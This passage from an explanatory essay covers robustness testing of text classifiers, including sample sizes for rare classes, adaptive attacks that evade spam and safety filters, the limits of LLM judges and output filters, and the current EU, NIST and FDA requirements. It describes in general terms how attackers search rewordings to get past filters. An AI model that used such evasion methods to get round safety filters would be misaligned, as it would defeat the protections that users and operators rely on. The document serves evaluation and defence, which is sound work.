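Rare classes make this much more expensive. Only dangerous reports can show how often the airline's classifier misses dangerous reports. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of them, the developer needs to test it on about 300, and it has to catch every one. If it misses even one, the developer can show only that the miss rate is below about 1.6%. If 1% of reports are dangerous, someone has to label about 30,000 random reports to find 300 dangerous ones. At the price per label that Redwood Research paid for its injury filter, this would cost around $10,000. The developer could save money by collecting dangerous reports from other sources, but these might be easier or harder to catch than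 the ones the classifier will process in use.

The 3/n limit applies only if the test inputs are independent and come from the same source as the inputs in use. An attacker breaks this condition by choosing inputs that are likely to make the model fail. Even when the limit applies, a model that passes 3,000 random tests could still fail on 0.1% of inputs. If each new wording of a message has an independent 0.1% chance of fooling the model, someone who tries 3,000 wordings has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works.

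Real attackers may need fewer attempts, because they can learn from each response. They can also reuse any wording that works, so the failure rate on their messages could approach 100%.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A developer can run known attacks before release, but a fixed set of attacks doesn't show what happens when the attacker knows about the defence. Suppose a developer puts a spelling corrector in front of a spam filter. The corrector turns "netw0rk" back into "network", so the filter does well on a test set full of typos. An attacker who knows this can run each message through a similar corrector and keep only the changes that survive it, such as synonyms. These messages get through even though the filter still scores well on the typo test.

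*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a history of defences that looked strong against weak attacks until stronger attacks broke them. It recommends that researchers who propose a defence also try hard to break it.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that robustness is becoming harder to evaluate. In older research on images, an attacker could change each pixel by up to a small fixed amount and succeeded if the classifier chose the wrong label. Researchers could compare defences directly, though they still have not solved even this simpler problem. General-purpose language models accept any input and answer in free text, so attacks have no natural limit and people can disagree about whether an answer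 is harmful.

A fine-tuned text classifier falls between these two cases. It outputs one of a few labels, so it is usually clear whether the answer is wrong. But text has no equivalent of the pixel limit, so researchers still disagree about whether TextFooler's rewordings are fair. An operator who replaces the classifier with a prompted general-purpose model may get better answers, but the new system may also be harder to test.

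Rando and colleagues also criticise the use of language models to judge whether an attack has succeeded. Such a judge may count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. It can also miss the same harmful answers as the defence. Suppose an attack produces 100 harmful answers and the judge can detect 80 of them. If the developer builds an output filter from a similar model, the filter may block those same 80. The measured success rate would then be zero, although 20 harmful answers got through.

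Automatic searches may also miss the worst attacks. Programs reliably found stronger attacks on image classifiers than people did, but Rando and colleagues report that skilled people are still better than programs at attacking general-purpose models. People's advantage may be shrinking, since a language model proposed most of the edits in Hu and colleagues' attacks on the decision model Jev.

Many developers rent a model from another company instead of running their own. The provider may update it without notice, so last month's test results may apply to a version no longer in use.

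Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are probably harder to attack on average, but they think the worst case has barely improved. They also acknowledge that the older problems were artificial, and that the new ones may seem harder because researchers are finally studying realistic attackers. This seems right, but it does not help a developer who needs to know whether a particular model is safe to release.

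### How much testing is enough

If nobody has a reason to fool a classifier, testing it on held-out data and monitoring it after release may be enough. A good held-out test measures how well the model handles the text people actually write, and monitoring can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

The main difficulty is labelling, because the airline's inspectors would have to read some unflagged reports too to find missed faults. In a random sample of 300, they could expect to find 0.6 dangerous reports before the attack and 2.5 after it, so they could learn little from finding one or two. A sample of 2,000 would contain about four before the attack and 16 after it, a clear difference. But the inspectors would then have to read seven times as many unflagged reports as the classifier originally flagged, so the classifier would no longer save them much work.

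Software that detects attacks would be cheaper but may be hard to build. Vassilev and colleagues cite Tramèr's result that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so a developer who can't classify them robustly should not expect to detect them easily. Monitoring also finds failures only after they have happened, which may be acceptable when a model misses a billing code but not when it misses a dangerous fault in an aircraft.

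A fixed set of stress tests takes relatively little work, because a developer can reuse it for every new version and training run. It can expose weaknesses that an ordinary test misses, such as the word-overlap shortcut. It may also cover much of what real attackers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 pages that the detector was unsure about. They identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

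This is weaker evidence for simple tests than it first appears, because the researchers looked only at pages where the detector had low confidence. They would have missed any attack that produced a wrong answer with high confidence. Attackers may also use different methods against image-based phishing detectors than against text classifiers.

The bigger weakness of fixed tests is that developers can train for them. BERT, for example, got a perfect score on HANS after training on its templates, but did not fully learn the general rule. A fixed test can also give a misleading failure rate if, like AdvGLUE, it contains examples chosen because other models failed on them.

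The strictest view is that only adaptive attacks or mathematical proofs provide good evidence of robustness. This view is most convincing when someone will probably search for failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an attacker can often reduce a model's accuracy from superhuman to the level of random guessing. Good performance on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence that a spam filter or a safety filter will withstand attack.

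Adaptive testing takes skilled people and a lot of time, which Vassilev and colleagues think is one reason researchers often do it badly. Developers who attack their own models may also stop too early, since finding a failure delays the release. A failed attack shows only that these testers could not break the model with the time and access they had. Testers need to report the number of queries, the permitted edits and what they knew about the defence, because readers can't judge how much the result means without these details.

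Proofs don't depend on the tester's skill, but they cover only the changes the developer has defined. Vassilev and colleagues note that formal verification, which proves properties of software mathematically, is so expensive that even in fields such as avionics, engineers use it mainly where regulations require it. Extending it to large models needs more research.

Because a defence can reduce ordinary accuracy, Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing accuracy, robustness and fairness together, although this makes testing more expensive still.

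Companies often put several filters around a model and keep the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this has protected users but worry that the secrecy and complexity prevent outside researchers from testing the whole system properly. An operator could reduce that problem by giving a few trusted testers full access.

Adaptive testing takes too many resources to require for every classifier. A tool that sorts hospital notes would probably benefit more from a larger sample of rare diagnoses. Adaptive testing is easier to justify for a spam filter, because spammers will adapt their messages to evade it after release.

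### What the EU, NIST and the FDA require

None of the main official documents sets a numerical robustness test for text models. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding requirement. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. It also requires measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. But it gives no numbers for an appropriate level, and it leaves benchmarks and measurement methods to later work.

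Article 15 does not apply yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponed rules include Article 15. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Danish Standards says lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the rules took effect. Those standards could eventually specify tests in more detail than the Act does.

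Many text classifiers will fall outside these rules. The stand-alone high-risk category covers areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. It would include a classifier that sorts job applications, but usually not a spam filter.

The guidance in NIST's report is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues set no acceptable level of risk in it because they think that level depends too much on how a model is used. They also say the field lacks reliable benchmarks, so results from different papers often can't be compared. Their advice is therefore more useful for planning a test than for deciding whether a model has passed.

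The FDA's most relevant document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. It recommends what manufacturers should submit when they apply to sell a medical device that uses AI. Its recommendations are non-binding, and the FDA has marked it "not for implementation". It covers rare cases in more detail than attacks. The FDA recommends test data from clinical sites that did not supply the training data, and suggests that three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also wants results broken down by features such as patients' age, sex and ethnicity, disease characteristics and clinical site, because good overall results can hide poor results in a subgroup.

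The draft asks for a reasonable number of patients in each subgroup, but requires enough for a statistically reliable result only when the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. This is understandable, since rare groups are hard to recruit. But if a device makes no errors on a subgroup of 30 patients, its true error rate there could still be nearly 10%.

Manufacturers should also test how a device performs under "reasonably foreseeable" changes in its inputs, to the extent that the risk justifies it. For a device that reads clinical notes, these changes could include typos, abbreviations and different ways of describing the same symptom. The draft leaves manufacturers to decide which changes to test and how much loss of accuracy is acceptable.

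Its section on cybersecurity lists model evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to cause a wrong classification. It suggests adversarial training as one defence and calls for manufacturers to explain any loss of accuracy. The minimum tests are fuzz testing, which feeds malformed inputs to the software, and penetration testing, in which authorised testers try to break in. A device could pass both and still change its answer when someone rewords a symptom, because a well-written rewording is neither malformed input nor a break-in.

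The FDA seems to be asking more questions about AI security. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a "dramatic increase" in such questions, including some about devices that never connect to the internet. The firm advises manufacturers, so it sees many of these questions but also has a reason to emphasise them. The firm's examples concern data management, poisoned training data and access to personal data, not reworded inputs.

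In October 2026, Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA's top priorities for the next 12 months included finalising the 2025 draft guidance and writing new guidance on generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) had published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. In it, the FDA assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Under this approach, a system that orders treatment by itself should need stronger evidence than one that suggests a billing code. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

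FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to an AI device in advance. McCoy and colleagues' results with 100 BERT models show why such a plan should include stress tests for every retrained model.

A single pass mark for robustness would be hard to set because attack success rates depend heavily on which rewordings count as valid. Morris and colleagues showed this with a stricter version of TextFooler. A rule that attacks must succeed less than 20% of the time would mean little unless it also specified the permitted edits, the number of queries and how people should check that the edits had not changed the correct answer. Even then, developers could train their models against the specified attack. A regulator could more easily set a minimum recall on a rare class,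 measured on a sufficiently large sample of real cases.

### What developers report

There is little systematic evidence about what developers test before release. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but had no tools for studying or preventing them. One respondent said the subject "looks futuristic". The survey predates ChatGPT, and attacks on language models have since become much better known, so practice may have improved.

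The FDA's draft would do little to fill this gap. It recommends that public summaries of AI devices describe the type of model, its limitations, the training and test data, and the statistical confidence of its predictions. It does not list robustness to altered inputs, so a manufacturer could include every recommended item without reporting how the model performs when a doctor words a note differently.

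The EU's rules may lead to more disclosure. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider has tested it. This requirement will apply from the same new dates as Article 15. But without a common test, two providers could report robustness figures from attacks of very different strength.

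Research papers can leave out important details too, as when Tong and colleagues gave recall for a rare class without precision.

A useful summary of the airline classifier's test results could fit on one page. It would give recall and precision, the number of dangerous reports in the test, and the range of results over several training runs. It would also give recall after an attack on the dangerous reports, along with the permitted edits, the number of queries per report, and the share of altered reports that experts still considered dangerous. The developer could publish all this without revealing the wordings that fooled the classifier.
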